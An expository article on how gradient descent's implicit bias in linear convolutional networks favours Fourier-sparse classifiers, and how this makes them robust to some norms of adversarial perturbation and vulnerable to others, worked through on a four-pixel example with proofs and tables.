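# Fourier-domain implicit bias of convolutional networks and vulnerability to perturbations in particular norms

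## Linear classifiers, convolutions and the Fourier transform

Convolutional networks process an image by sliding arrays of weights, called filters, across it. Like other large neural networks, they usually have more weights than they need to fit their training data, so many settings of the weights fit equally well. Implicit bias is the training procedure's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others when no term in the training objective favors them. In convolutional networks, part of this bias concerns spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine waves into which a Fourier transform splits an image. This bias matters for security because an attacker can make a network misclassify an image by changing it slightly, and which slight changes work depends on the solution that training reached.

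Researchers understand the bias best in linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear steps between layers. Two examples are a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, and a network with a convolution layer followed by a fully connected output layer. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs and can represent any such sum. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proved that the two still end at different classifiers when trained on the same data by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error fastest. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) showed that the two networks are therefore robust to different kinds of perturbation, although neither was trained on perturbed examples.

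### Linear classifiers and margins

Write an input as a vector x of D numbers, for instance the brightness of D pixels, and its label as y, either +1 or −1. A linear classifier has a weight vector β, the linear predictor, and computes the inner product ⟨β, x⟩ = β[0]x[0] + … + β[D−1]x[D−1]. The sign of this number is the predicted label. The inputs with ⟨β, x⟩ = 0 form a flat decision boundary through the origin. (Many classifiers also add a constant, which shifts the boundary away from the origin. It plays no part in what follows.)

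A training set is linearly separable if some β gets every label right, meaning y⟨β, x⟩ > 0 for every training pair. When one such β exists, infinitely many do. The usual way to rank them is by margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, which equals the smallest value of y⟨β, x⟩ divided by the length of β. Multiplying β by a positive number changes no prediction and no distance, so we can fix the scale by requiring the smallest y⟨β, x⟩ to equal 1. A predictor on this scale is "scaled to margin 1". Its distance to the nearest point is 1 over its length, so the shortest such predictor has the largest margin.

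One tiny example will serve throughout. The training set has a single point, x = (3, 1, 1, 1), with label +1: a strip of four pixels, the first brighter than the rest. Three of the many predictors that fit it, all scaled to margin 1, are

- (1/3, 0, 0, 0), which reads only the bright pixel;
- (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which reads the average brightness;
- (1/4, 1/12, 1/12, 1/12), which is x/12.

The first two have length 1/3, which puts the boundary at distance 3 from x. The third, x/12, has length 1/√12, about 0.289, which puts the boundary at distance √12, about 3.46. No linear boundary through the origin can be farther from x, because the origin is at distance √12. The training data give no reason to prefer x/12 to the other two.

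### Perturbations and the norms that measure them

An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change to the input that flips the decision, so that ⟨β, x + δ⟩ and ⟨β, x⟩ have opposite signs. A norm measures the size of the change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, includes the norm and the permitted radius in its definition of robustness, and adds that neither of the two most common norms perfectly models human perception. Three norms recur in this literature. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel.

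The radii below show the difference. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) used them for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1.

| Norm | Radius | What the radius permits | How it tends to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.03 | a change of 0.03 to every number at once | faint noise over the whole picture |
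| ℓ2 | 0.5 | one number by 0.5, or all of them by about 0.009 | a faint overall change or a small visible spot |
| ℓ1 | 12 | twelve numbers from 0 to 1, or all of them by about 0.004 | a few strong specks, if the attacker concentrates the change |

These sets of permitted changes overlap, but none contains another. The full ℓ∞ perturbation in the first row has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7 and an ℓ1 norm of about 92, both far above the radii allowed in those norms. Twelve full-strength specks stay within the ℓ1 radius but exceed the ℓ∞ radius by a factor of more than 30. Standard inequalities limit how much the norms can differ. For a vector of d numbers, the ℓ2 norm is between 1 and √d times the ℓ∞ norm, and the ℓ1 norm is between 1 and √d times the ℓ2 norm. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses these inequalities to extend its proofs from one norm to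 another. But √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, and a guarantee whose radius shrinks by that factor is of little practical use.

Increasing robustness in one norm can reduce it in another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical model, and found similar trade-offs on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training set. The linear networks of the puzzle differ in their preferred norm without such training.

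### Circular convolution

A convolution layer computes each output from shifted copies of its input. In the circular version the input wraps around, so that the last pixel has the first as its neighbour. For a filter w and an input x, both of length D,

(w ⋆ x)[d] = (1/√D) · Σₖ w[k] · x[(d − k) mod D].

With the filter w = (1, 1, 0, 0) and D = 4, the factor 1/√D is 1/2, so each output is the average of a pixel and its left neighbour, and (3, 1, 1, 1) becomes (2, 2, 1, 1). This filter is as long as the input ("full-width"), although two of its entries are zero. Filters in practical networks are much shorter than the image, and the image is usually padded with zeros instead of wrapping around. Gunasekar and colleagues chose the circular, full-width case to simplify the analysis, and noted that the results extend directly to two-dimensional images.

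Deep-learning software computes a slightly different sum, called cross-correlation in signal processing, with x[(d + k) mod D] in place of x[(d − k) mod D]. The difference does not matter here, because the linear predictor is still a true circular convolution of the two layers' weights. If the first layer cross-correlates x with w₁ and the output layer takes the inner product of the result with w₂, collecting the terms that multiply each pixel gives β = w₁ ⋆ w₂. The convolutional network can also express every linear predictor, since setting w₁ = (√D, 0, …, 0) makes the first layer pass its input on unchanged, and w₂ can then be set to any desired β.

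### The discrete Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites a vector as a sum of waves. A hat marks the coefficients:

x̂[k] = (1/√D) · Σₚ x[p] · e^(−2πi·kp/D), for k = 0, …, D − 1.

The coefficient x̂[k] is generally a complex number, and it gives the strength and position of the wave that completes k cycles across the input. For real inputs, the coefficients at k and D − k are complex conjugates and together describe one real wave. A four-pixel input therefore has three frequencies: the constant (k = 0), one cycle across the input (k = 1 and 3), and the alternation + − + − (k = 2), which is the highest frequency that four pixels can represent.

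For the running example the coefficients are easy to work out. The constant one is half the sum of the pixels, 6/2 = 3. At k = 2 it is (3 − 1 + 1 − 1)/2 = 1. At k = 1 it is (3 − i − 1 + i)/2 = 1, and k = 3 gives the same. So x̂ = (3, 1, 1, 1), identical to x. Adding the waves back up confirms it:

(1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) + (1, 0, −1, 0) + (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) = (3, 1, 1, 1).

The coincidence comes from the choice of example. The vector x is the sum of the spike (2, 0, 0, 0) and the flat vector (1, 1, 1, 1), and the DFT turns each into the other.

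With the factor 1/√D, the DFT preserves inner products and the ℓ2 norm, so x and x̂ have the same Euclidean length. It does not generally preserve the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. The spike has ℓ1 norm 2 and ℓ∞ norm 2, whereas its transform has ℓ1 norm 4 and ℓ∞ norm 1. A change to one pixel spreads thinly over all frequencies, and a change to one frequency likewise spreads over all pixels. An attack budget in pixels and the same budget in Fourier coefficients therefore permit quite different perturbations, unless the norm is ℓ2.

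Waves are useful here because they make convolution simple. *Discovering Transforms* (Bamieh, 2018) derives the DFT from this requirement instead of postulating it. If a circular shift by one position only multiplies a nonzero vector by some number λ, each entry must be λ times its neighbour. After D shifts the vector is back where it started, so λ^D = 1. Exactly D complex numbers satisfy this equation, spaced evenly around the unit circle, and the corresponding vectors are the D waves of the DFT.

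A circular convolution is a weighted sum of shifted copies of its input. Shifting wave k by l positions multiplies it by e^(−2πi·kl/D), so convolving it with w multiplies it by (1/√D) · Σₗ w[l] · e^(−2πi·kl/D), which is ŵ[k], and produces no other waves. Since every input is a sum of waves, the coefficients of w ⋆ x are ŵ[k] · x̂[k], a result known as the convolution theorem. The averaging filter above has ŵ = (1, (1−i)/2, 0, (1+i)/2). Multiplying by x̂ leaves the constant part at 3, weakens the one-cycle wave and removes the alternation, which gives the coefficients of the filter's output, (2, 2, 1, 1).

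For the two-layer convolutional network, the theorem gives β̂[k] = ŵ₁[k] · ŵ₂[k], so the predictor's Fourier coefficient at each frequency is the product of two numbers, one from each layer.

### Which classifier gradient descent finds

Gradient descent needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier does. Two common choices are the exponential loss e^(−u) and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−u)), summed over the training points, with u = y⟨β, x⟩. Both approach zero as u grows but never reach it. On separable data, lengthening any β that gets all labels right therefore drives the loss toward zero, so no finite β minimizes it. The LessWrong post *GD's Implicit Bias on Separable Data* points out that gradient descent could in principle keep the first separating direction it reached and from then on only lengthen β.

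That is not what happens. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent applied directly to β converges in direction to the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier. This holds for every separable dataset, every starting point and every sufficiently small step size. More exactly, after t steps

β(t) = β* · log t + a remainder,

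where β* is the shortest vector with y⟨β*, x⟩ ≥ 1 for all training points. The remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets and never grows faster than log log t, so β* dominates in the end.

With the exponential loss, each gradient step adds to β a multiple of Σ e^(−y⟨β, x⟩) · y · x, a weighted sum of the training points. As β grows, the weights become very unequal. If one point has y⟨β, x⟩ = 10 and another has 20, the first has about 22,000 times the weight of the second. Soon only the points nearest the boundary contribute noticeably, and the starting value of β is negligible next to its length. β then becomes a combination of those points' y · x terms with nonnegative coefficients, which is the optimality condition for the maximum margin.

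In the running example there is only one point, so every step adds a positive multiple of x = (3, 1, 1, 1). The direction of the weights β therefore tends to that of x from any starting point, and the limit scaled to margin 1 is x/12. Convergence is very slow. With the exponential loss, step size 0.1 and starting weights (0, 1, −1, 0), which are at right angles to x, β is still about 35 degrees away from x after a thousand steps. After a million steps the loss is below one millionth, but the angle is still about 19 degrees. Soudry and colleagues showed that the loss typically falls like 1/t, while the distance to the limiting direction shrinks only like 1/log t. They saw a similar pattern when they trained an ordinary nonlinear convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%,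 even though the loss on those images more than doubled. The theorem does not cover that network, so the experiment is suggestive at most.

The result depends on the optimizer. In the same work, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, also reached zero training error on a small two-dimensional dataset. After two million epochs, however, its weight vector still did not point in the maximum-margin direction. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximizes a margin measured in a different norm.

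The classifier that gradient descent approaches also depends on which parameters are adjusted. In a network with several layers, gradient descent adjusts the layers' weights, and β changes only as a result. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that fully connected linear networks of any depth still approach the Euclidean maximum-margin direction, provided that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. On the running example, such a network ends at x/12. A two-layer convolutional network, whose predictor is a product at every frequency, ends instead at a classifier that uses few frequencies.

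## Why gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network favours few frequencies

In the two-layer convolutional network that Gunasekar and colleagues studied, gradient descent adjusts the full-width filter w₁ and the output weights w₂ to reduce the exponential loss on separable data. Their theorem concerns the direction in which the linear predictor β grows. Under several convergence conditions, it tends to the direction of the solution of

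minimize ‖β̂‖₁ subject to y⟨β, x⟩ ≥ 1 for every training point,

where ‖β̂‖₁ = |β̂[0]| + … + |β̂[D−1]| is the sum of the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients. The fully connected network minimizes the Euclidean length ‖β‖₂ under the same constraints. Faghri and colleagues restate the convolutional result as an implicit bias towards Fourier sparsity, meaning predictors with few nonzero Fourier coefficients.

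On the running example, x = (3, 1, 1, 1) with label +1, the two criteria select different predictors. Here are the three candidates from before, all scaled to margin 1:

| β | β̂ | ‖β‖₂ | ‖β̂‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 0, 0, 0) | (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6) | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6) | (1/3, 0, 0, 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| x/12 = (1/4, 1/12, 1/12, 1/12) | (1/4, 1/12, 1/12, 1/12) | 0.289 | 0.500 |

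The fully connected network ends at x/12. The convolutional network ends at the averaging predictor (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which has all its weight on frequency 0. The DFT preserves inner products, and the largest Fourier coefficient of x is 3, so ⟨β, x⟩ is at most 3‖β̂‖₁. A margin of 1 therefore requires ‖β̂‖₁ ≥ 1/3, and among predictors with that margin, only the averaging predictor has ‖β̂‖₁ = 1/3.

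### A separate pair of weights for each frequency

By the convolution theorem, β̂[k] = ŵ₁[k] · ŵ₂[k]. The network therefore multiplies each frequency of the input by two weights, one per layer, and combines the frequencies only in the last layer's sum. This makes it a linear diagonal network, so called because its first-layer matrix is nonzero only on the diagonal. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) notes that such networks have become a common first model for studying gradient-based training. Ordinary diagonal networks have one pair of weights for each input coordinate, such as a pixel, while the convolutional network has one pair of complex weights for each frequency.

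The two networks must match in training as well as in their outputs, since a fully connected network can compute the same outputs too. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that the Fourier transform of every gradient step in the convolutional network is the corresponding gradient step in the diagonal one. This depends on the DFT preserving lengths and angles. Most other changes of coordinates would stretch some directions of the weight space and so alter the path of gradient descent.

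Training a fully connected network cannot favour pixels, frequencies or any other set of axes, because rotating the inputs and the first layer's weights together changes neither the network's outputs nor the size of its weights.

### Small weights for the margin achieved

Although the weights grow without limit, their direction satisfies a condition that involves their size. Gunasekar and colleagues proved this for every linear model whose predictor is a homogeneous polynomial in the weights, which means that multiplying all weights by a constant c multiplies β by a fixed power of c. In a two-layer network the power is 2, so doubling all weights quadruples β. If the loss tends to zero and the weights and gradients converge in direction, the limiting direction of the weights is that of a stationary point of

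minimize ‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖² subject to y⟨β, x⟩ ≥ 1 for every training point.

The proof adds up the gradient steps. As in direct training of β, the points nearest the boundary come to dominate the negative gradient with respect to β. Gradient descent multiplies this gradient by the derivative of β with respect to the weights to get a step for the weights. Because β is homogeneous in the weights, the direction of that derivative settles once the weights' direction does. From then on, all steps point nearly the same way. The weights equal their starting values plus the sum of all steps, and the starting values become negligible, so the weights come to point the same way as the steps. This alignment is the first-order condition for the constrained problem above.

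Homogeneity is also needed because it ensures that requiring a margin of 2 instead of 1 only rescales the solution. In other models, this change can produce a different classifier, and the solution with the smallest weights for margin 1 then has no special connection with the limit of training.

The remaining step is to translate a small sum of squared weights into a property of β. For each architecture, Gunasekar and colleagues computed the smallest sum of squared weights with which the network can realize a given β. This minimum is the induced regularizer. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) calls such quantities representation costs and also studies them for networks with nonlinearities.

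In the convolutional network, the calculation separates into one small problem per frequency. Two numbers a = ŵ₁[k] and b = ŵ₂[k] must have the product β̂[k], and their squared magnitudes should be as small as possible. Since (|a| − |b|)² is never negative,

|a|² + |b|² ≥ 2|a||b| = 2|β̂[k]|,

with equality when |a| = |b|. (This is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. To get a product of 4, the factors 4 and 1 have squares that add up to 17, while 2 and 2 give only 8.) Summing over the frequencies gives 2‖β̂‖₁. Because the DFT preserves Euclidean length, this is also the sum of squares of the original weights w₁ and w₂.

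In the fully connected network, the first layer has matrix W₁, the second has vector w₂, and β = W₁w₂. The length of β is at most the product of the two layers' sizes, where a layer's size is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. By the same inequality, the minimum sum of squared weights across both layers is 2‖β‖₂. A single hidden unit attains this minimum when its incoming weights point along β with length √‖β‖₂ and its outgoing weight is √‖β‖₂.

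The architectures differ because each additional frequency in the convolutional network requires its own pair of weights. In the fully connected network, one hidden unit can respond to any mixture of frequencies, and the sum of squares depends only on the mixture's length. For the averaging predictor in the running example, the convolutional network can achieve a sum of squares of 2/3 by setting all four entries of both w₁ and w₂ to about 0.289, and the fully connected network also needs 2/3. For x/12, the convolutional network needs at least 1, while the fully connected network needs only about 0.577.

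### Why the penalty leaves frequencies at zero

Minimising a sum of magnitudes produces exact zeros where minimising a sum of squares does not. Adding a small amount ε of frequency 2, the alternating wave, to the averaging predictor β̂ = (1/3, 0, 0, 0) raises ⟨β, x⟩ by ε, because x̂[2] = 1. The margin therefore stays at 1 if β̂[0] falls by ε/3, because x̂[0] = 3. Together, these changes increase ‖β̂‖₁ by ε − ε/3 = 2ε/3 however small ε is, so the best value for β̂[2] is exactly zero.

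The same change shortens the predictor when ε is small. Its squared length goes from 1/9 to (1/3 − ε/3)² + ε² = 1/9 − 2ε/9 + 10ε²/9, and for small ε the decrease of 2ε/9 is larger than the increase of 10ε²/9. A new coefficient of size ε adds only ε² to the squared ℓ2 norm, so minimizing that norm gives some weight to every frequency present in x. The same coefficient adds ε to the ℓ1 norm, so a frequency is worth including under that norm only if it contributes as much margin per unit as the best alternative.

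With several training points, the comparison involves all the points at the margin. Let z be a sum of these points, each multiplied by its label and a nonnegative weight. A predictor scaled to margin 1 minimizes ‖β̂‖₁ exactly when some such z meets two requirements:

- at every frequency that β uses, ẑ[k] has magnitude 1 and the same phase as β̂[k];
- at every other frequency, ẑ[k] has magnitude at most 1.

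In the example, z = x/3 has ẑ = (1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which permits weight only on frequency 0. The number of training points also limits the number of frequencies, because N margin constraints always allow a solution with at most N waves. This limit is strong for one training point but has no effect when the dataset has more images than frequencies. In that case, the penalty still discourages spreading β over many frequencies, but it need not produce many exact zeros.

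*Depth Without the Magic* (2021) identifies the absence of an explicit penalty as the remarkable feature of such results. People who want a sparse classifier usually add an ℓ1 term to the training objective, but here the arrangement of the weights has a similar effect. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) reports a related result, that diagonal networks trained from infinitesimally small starting weights minimize a modified ℓ1 norm.

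‖β̂‖₁ does not favour low frequencies, since exchanging the coefficients of a low and a high frequency leaves the sum unchanged. Frequency 0 dominates in the example only because x has its largest Fourier coefficient there. If the second and fourth pixels change sign, the input becomes (3, −1, 1, −1), with Fourier coefficients (1, 1, 3, 1). The convolutional network then ends at (1/6, −1/6, 1/6, −1/6), which uses only the highest frequency that four pixels can represent.

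The ℓ1 norm treats all frequencies equally except the lowest and the highest, which it slightly favours. The constant wave (the lowest frequency) and the alternating wave (the highest) each have a single Fourier coefficient, while every wave in between has two, at k and D − k, so its ℓ1 norm is larger by a factor of √2 for the same Euclidean length. Because the lowest and highest frequencies have the same advantage, Fourier sparsity does not imply smoothness. A sparse predictor can vary as fast across the image as the pixels allow.

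### Stationary weights and stationary predictors

The argument so far has a gap because the result about small weights guarantees only a stationary point, a solution that no small permitted change improves to first order. Minimizing the squared weights and minimizing ‖β̂‖₁ have the same best solutions, but Gunasekar and colleagues pointed out that their stationary points can differ. A stationary point for the weights may therefore correspond to a predictor with no special significance.

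In the running example, suppose both layers start with no frequency-0 component, so ŵ₁[0] = ŵ₂[0] = 0. The gradient step for each of these two numbers is proportional to the other, so both stay at zero throughout training. If the weights at the other three frequencies all start at the same positive value, the loss still goes to zero, but the network ends at β̂ = (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), where ‖β̂‖₁ = 1 is three times the minimum.

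This solution is stationary in weight space but not among predictors. Changing both zero weights at frequency 0 by ε changes β̂[0] by only ε², so there is no first-order improvement. Raising β̂[0] directly by ε adds 3ε to ⟨β, x⟩, which allows the other three coefficients to fall by 3ε in total, so ‖β̂‖₁ drops by 2ε.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, gave an even smaller example, a diagonal network with the single training input (1, 2) and label +1. Both layers start at (1, 0). The second input coordinate is larger, but its weights stay at zero throughout training, so the layers, scaled to margin 1, end at (1, 0) again. This limit is not even a local optimum, because changing both layers to (√(1 − ε), √(ε/2)) keeps the margin at 1 and reduces the sum of squared weights from 2 to 2 − ε.

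For fully connected linear networks, Vardi and colleagues proved that if training brings the loss below 1, the limit is always a global optimum in weight space. They proved the same for two-layer linear networks with missing connections but no shared weights, provided that no hidden unit ends with all its incoming weights at zero. They consider that condition reasonable in practice. In a diagonal network, however, a zero coefficient in β means a hidden unit with zero weight, so the condition excludes exactly the sparse predictors and the result is of little help here. But their counterexample for diagonal networks relies on a specially chosen starting point, and they did not estimate how likely a random one is to lead to such a limit.

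Gunasekar and colleagues closed the gap for the two-layer convolutional network by working directly with the predictor. Let z now be the limiting direction of the negative gradient with respect to β, suitably scaled. For the weights to be stationary, each layer's coefficient at frequency k must equal ẑ[k] times the complex conjugate of the other layer's coefficient. Where the coefficients are nonzero, this forces |ŵ₁[k]| = |ŵ₂[k]|, |ẑ[k]| = 1 and a match between the phases of ẑ[k] and β̂[k], as the ℓ1 problem requires. Where both coefficients are zero, the equation holds for any ẑ[k], so it remains to show that |ẑ[k]| is at most 1 there too.

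For this they examined how fast the weights grow. In a single step of size η,

ŵ₁[k] increases by η · ẑₜ[k] · ŵ₂[k]*, and ŵ₂[k] increases by η · ẑₜ[k] · ŵ₁[k]*,

where ẑₜ is the transform of the negative gradient at step t and the star denotes the complex conjugate. Late in training, the two layers' coefficients are nearly equal in magnitude and their phases are nearly aligned with the gradient. Each step then multiplies both by about 1 + η|ẑₜ[k]|. If |ẑ[k]| were larger at an unused frequency than at a used one, the unused frequency would grow by a larger factor at every step, and the ratio between them would increase without limit. It could not then have a vanishing share of the final predictor. Hence no unused frequency has a |ẑ[k]| above 1. Since the ℓ1 problem is convex, meeting these first-order conditions is enough for a global minimum. With more layers the problem is no longer convex,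 and the corresponding theorem promises only a stationary point.

### Multiplicative growth on the running example

When gradient descent adjusts β itself, every step adds a multiple of x, so the four Fourier coefficients approach the ratio 3 : 1 : 1 : 1. In the convolutional network, the amount added to each coefficient also depends on the current size of the weights. Sparsity develops because frequencies that are already larger increase their lead.

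Suppose both layers start at (0.2, 0, 0, 0). The predictor is then (0.02, 0, 0, 0), which depends only on the bright pixel, and its four Fourier coefficients all equal 0.01. With very small steps, the growth factor of β̂[0] is always the cube of the growth factor of the other coefficients, because x̂[0] is three times as large. By the time the loss has fallen to one millionth, β̂[0] has grown about 450-fold, to 4.53, and the others less than eightfold, to 0.077. In pixels, β is now about (2.38, 2.23, 2.23, 2.23), so the network gives all four pixels nearly equal weight.

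Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, ran a comparison of this kind with two pixels. They trained two-layer fully connected, diagonal and convolutional linear networks on the single input (1, 2) with a target output of 1. This is a regression task with squared error, so the weights settle at finite values instead of growing forever. The solutions with the smallest norms are

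- (0.2, 0.4) for the Euclidean norm, which corresponds to the fully connected network;
- (0, 0.5) for the ℓ1 norm in pixels, which corresponds to the diagonal network;
- (0.33, 0.33) for the ℓ1 norm of the Fourier coefficients, which corresponds to the convolutional network.

The three networks started at the same β but followed different paths. From small starting weights, gradient descent ended close to these solutions, largely regardless of the initial direction. The classification theorem describes only the limit of infinite training, and in a matching classification task the predictors still depended visibly on their starting values after two million steps, when the loss was around 10⁻⁵.

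### What the theorem assumes

The theorem for two-layer convolutional networks holds for almost all separable datasets, almost all starting weights and sufficiently small steps. The words "almost all" exclude starts like the one with no weight on frequency 0, which random initialization from a continuous distribution has zero probability of producing. Gunasekar and colleagues also assumed four things about the course of training:

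- The loss tends to zero. This is not automatic, because the loss is not a convex function of the two layers' weights.
- The weights converge in direction, and the limit classifies every training point correctly with a positive margin.
- The gradient with respect to β converges in direction, so that the balance among the training points nearest the boundary settles down.
- The phase of every Fourier coefficient of β converges. For frequencies that keep a share of the predictor this follows from the convergence of the weights. For frequencies whose share vanishes it is a separate assumption, and the growth argument uses it.

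These assumptions separate the question of which classifier training reaches from the question of whether training converges. But, as Yun and colleagues observed, nobody can check such conditions before training. Their later analysis removes some of the assumptions but still assumes that the gradient converges in direction.

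## Which perturbations such a classifier resists and which it does not

In the running example, the convolutional network ends at the averaging predictor, which has the smaller ‖β̂‖₁, and the fully connected network ends at x/12, which has the smaller ‖β‖₂. Both quantities also measure robustness. Adding a perturbation δ to a linear predictor's input changes its output by ⟨β, δ⟩ for any input. The largest change an attacker can cause within a fixed budget is therefore a norm of β.

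### Dual norms and the robust radius

Suppose the attacker may use any perturbation with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1, where ‖·‖ is some norm. The dual norm of β is the largest change in output that this budget allows:

‖β‖∗ = max ⟨β, δ⟩ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

An attacker's best perturbation depends on which pixel norm limits its size. If the ℓ∞ norm is at most 1, the best attack moves every pixel by 1, up where its weight in β is positive and down where it is negative, which changes the output by ‖β‖₁. If the ℓ1 norm is at most 1, the best attack moves only the pixel with the largest weight in absolute value, which changes the output by ‖β‖∞. If the ℓ2 norm is at most 1, the best attack moves the image in the direction of β, which changes the output by ‖β‖₂. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are therefore dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

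Now take a training point x with label y. A perturbation of size ε can lower y⟨β, x⟩ by at most ε‖β‖∗, and the best attack achieves exactly this. The point keeps its label against all such perturbations as long as y⟨β, x⟩ > ε‖β‖∗. For the whole training set, the point with the smallest y⟨β, x⟩ determines the limit:

robust radius = (smallest y⟨β, x⟩ in the training set) / ‖β‖∗.

If a predictor β is scaled to margin 1, every perturbation of norm less than 1/‖β‖∗ leaves all training labels correct, and some perturbation of exactly that norm puts a training point on the boundary. Among predictors scaled this way, the one with the smallest dual norm is therefore the most robust. Faghri and colleagues took this equivalence from *Robust Optimization*, a 2009 book by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, and gave a proof for general norms. When perturbations are measured in ℓ2, the radius is the Euclidean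 margin, which the fully connected network maximizes.

Unlike maximizing the robust radius, adversarial training requires choosing a perturbation size in advance. It then minimizes the average loss under the worst perturbation of each input up to that size. If the size is too large, the best classifier by this criterion gives every input the more common label. Even at the right size, as Faghri and colleagues point out, the average loss can be low when a point is misclassified, because the classifier is highly confident on the others. But the robust radius makes sense only when some classifier gets every training label right.

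### The norm in which the convolutional network is optimal

The Fourier-ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation, ‖δ̂‖∞, is the magnitude of its largest Fourier coefficient. A budget of ε in this norm lets the attacker add every wave at once, each with a coefficient of magnitude up to ε. Because the DFT preserves inner products,

⟨β, δ⟩ = ⟨β̂, δ̂⟩ ≤ ‖β̂‖₁ · ‖δ̂‖∞.

The two sides are equal when every δ̂[k] has magnitude ε and the same phase as β̂[k]. This δ is a real image because δ̂ inherits the conjugate symmetry of β̂. The dual of the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm is therefore ‖β̂‖₁, which the two-layer convolutional network minimizes. By the same argument, the dual of the Fourier-ℓ1 norm is ‖β̂‖∞.

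It follows that gradient descent on this network converges in direction to a classifier whose Fourier-ℓ∞ radius is the largest that any linear classifier can have on the same training set. Faghri and colleagues state this as a corollary of the theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues. The corollary inherits every assumption of that theorem and describes only the limit of infinite training. Within those limits, the robustness costs nothing extra. An explicit penalty on ‖β̂‖₁ leads an ordinary linear classifier to the same place as the strength of the penalty goes to zero. (The optimizer is another lever: coordinate descent on β maximizes the pixel-ℓ∞ radius and sign gradient descent the pixel-ℓ1 radius, while for Adam the favoured margin depends on the learning-rate schedule, according to *Watch Your Step* (2026).)

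### Five radii for the running example

The dual norms give the complete profile of both networks on the training point x = (3, 1, 1, 1):

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of β | Convolutional | Fully connected | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier-ℓ∞ | ‖β̂‖₁ | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| pixel-ℓ1 | ‖β‖∞ | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| ℓ2 | ‖β‖₂ | 3 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| pixel-ℓ∞ | ‖β‖₁ | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Fourier-ℓ1 | ‖β̂‖∞ | 3 | 4 | 6 |

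Each row uses a different unit, so numbers in different rows are not comparable. The last column is the norm of x, which is its distance from the origin, and no boundary through the origin can be farther from x than that.

For the convolutional network, lowering every pixel by 1.5 is the worst perturbation in all five norms. The result is (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), whose average is zero. The perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 3, a pixel-ℓ1 norm of 6, and one nonzero Fourier coefficient, of magnitude 3.

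The smallest successful attack on the fully connected network depends on the norm. Lowering the bright pixel by 4 gives (−1, 1, 1, 1), which is orthogonal to (3, 1, 1, 1) and therefore lies on the decision boundary. All four Fourier coefficients of this change have magnitude 2, which makes it the smallest such attack in Fourier-ℓ∞ as well as in pixel-ℓ1. In pixel-ℓ∞ and Fourier-ℓ1, the smallest attack lowers every pixel by 2. The averaging predictor reaches its boundary when every pixel is lowered by only 1.5, but it tolerates a larger change to a single pixel than the fully connected network does.

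The third candidate from before, (1/3, 0, 0, 0), has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its radius is 3 in pixel-ℓ∞ and 6 in Fourier-ℓ1, both the best possible, but only 1.5 in Fourier-ℓ∞.

### Waves, spikes and the uncertainty principle

Differences between norms are small with four pixels but large with D = 100. We compare three predictors of Euclidean length 1: a cosine wave with three cycles across the input, a single-pixel spike, and a comb with equal weights on every tenth pixel. The radii below assume that the nearest training point lies at Euclidean distance 1 from the boundary.

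| Predictor | ‖w‖₁ | ‖ŵ‖₁ | Pixel-ℓ∞ radius | Fourier-ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wave | 9.0 | 1.41 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| comb | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| spike | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

All three predictors resist ℓ2 perturbations equally well. The spike is nine times as robust as the wave to pixel-ℓ∞ perturbations, but the wave is seven times as robust as the spike to Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations. The wave's pixel-ℓ∞ radius is close to 0.1, the lowest that any predictor in this comparison could have, since ‖w‖₁ can never exceed √D times ‖w‖₂.

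No predictor can have both norms small. Each weight w[p] is a sum of the Fourier coefficients, each multiplied by a number of magnitude 1/√D, so no weight exceeds ‖ŵ‖₁/√D. Therefore

‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖∞ · ‖w‖₁ ≤ ‖ŵ‖₁ · ‖w‖₁ / √D.

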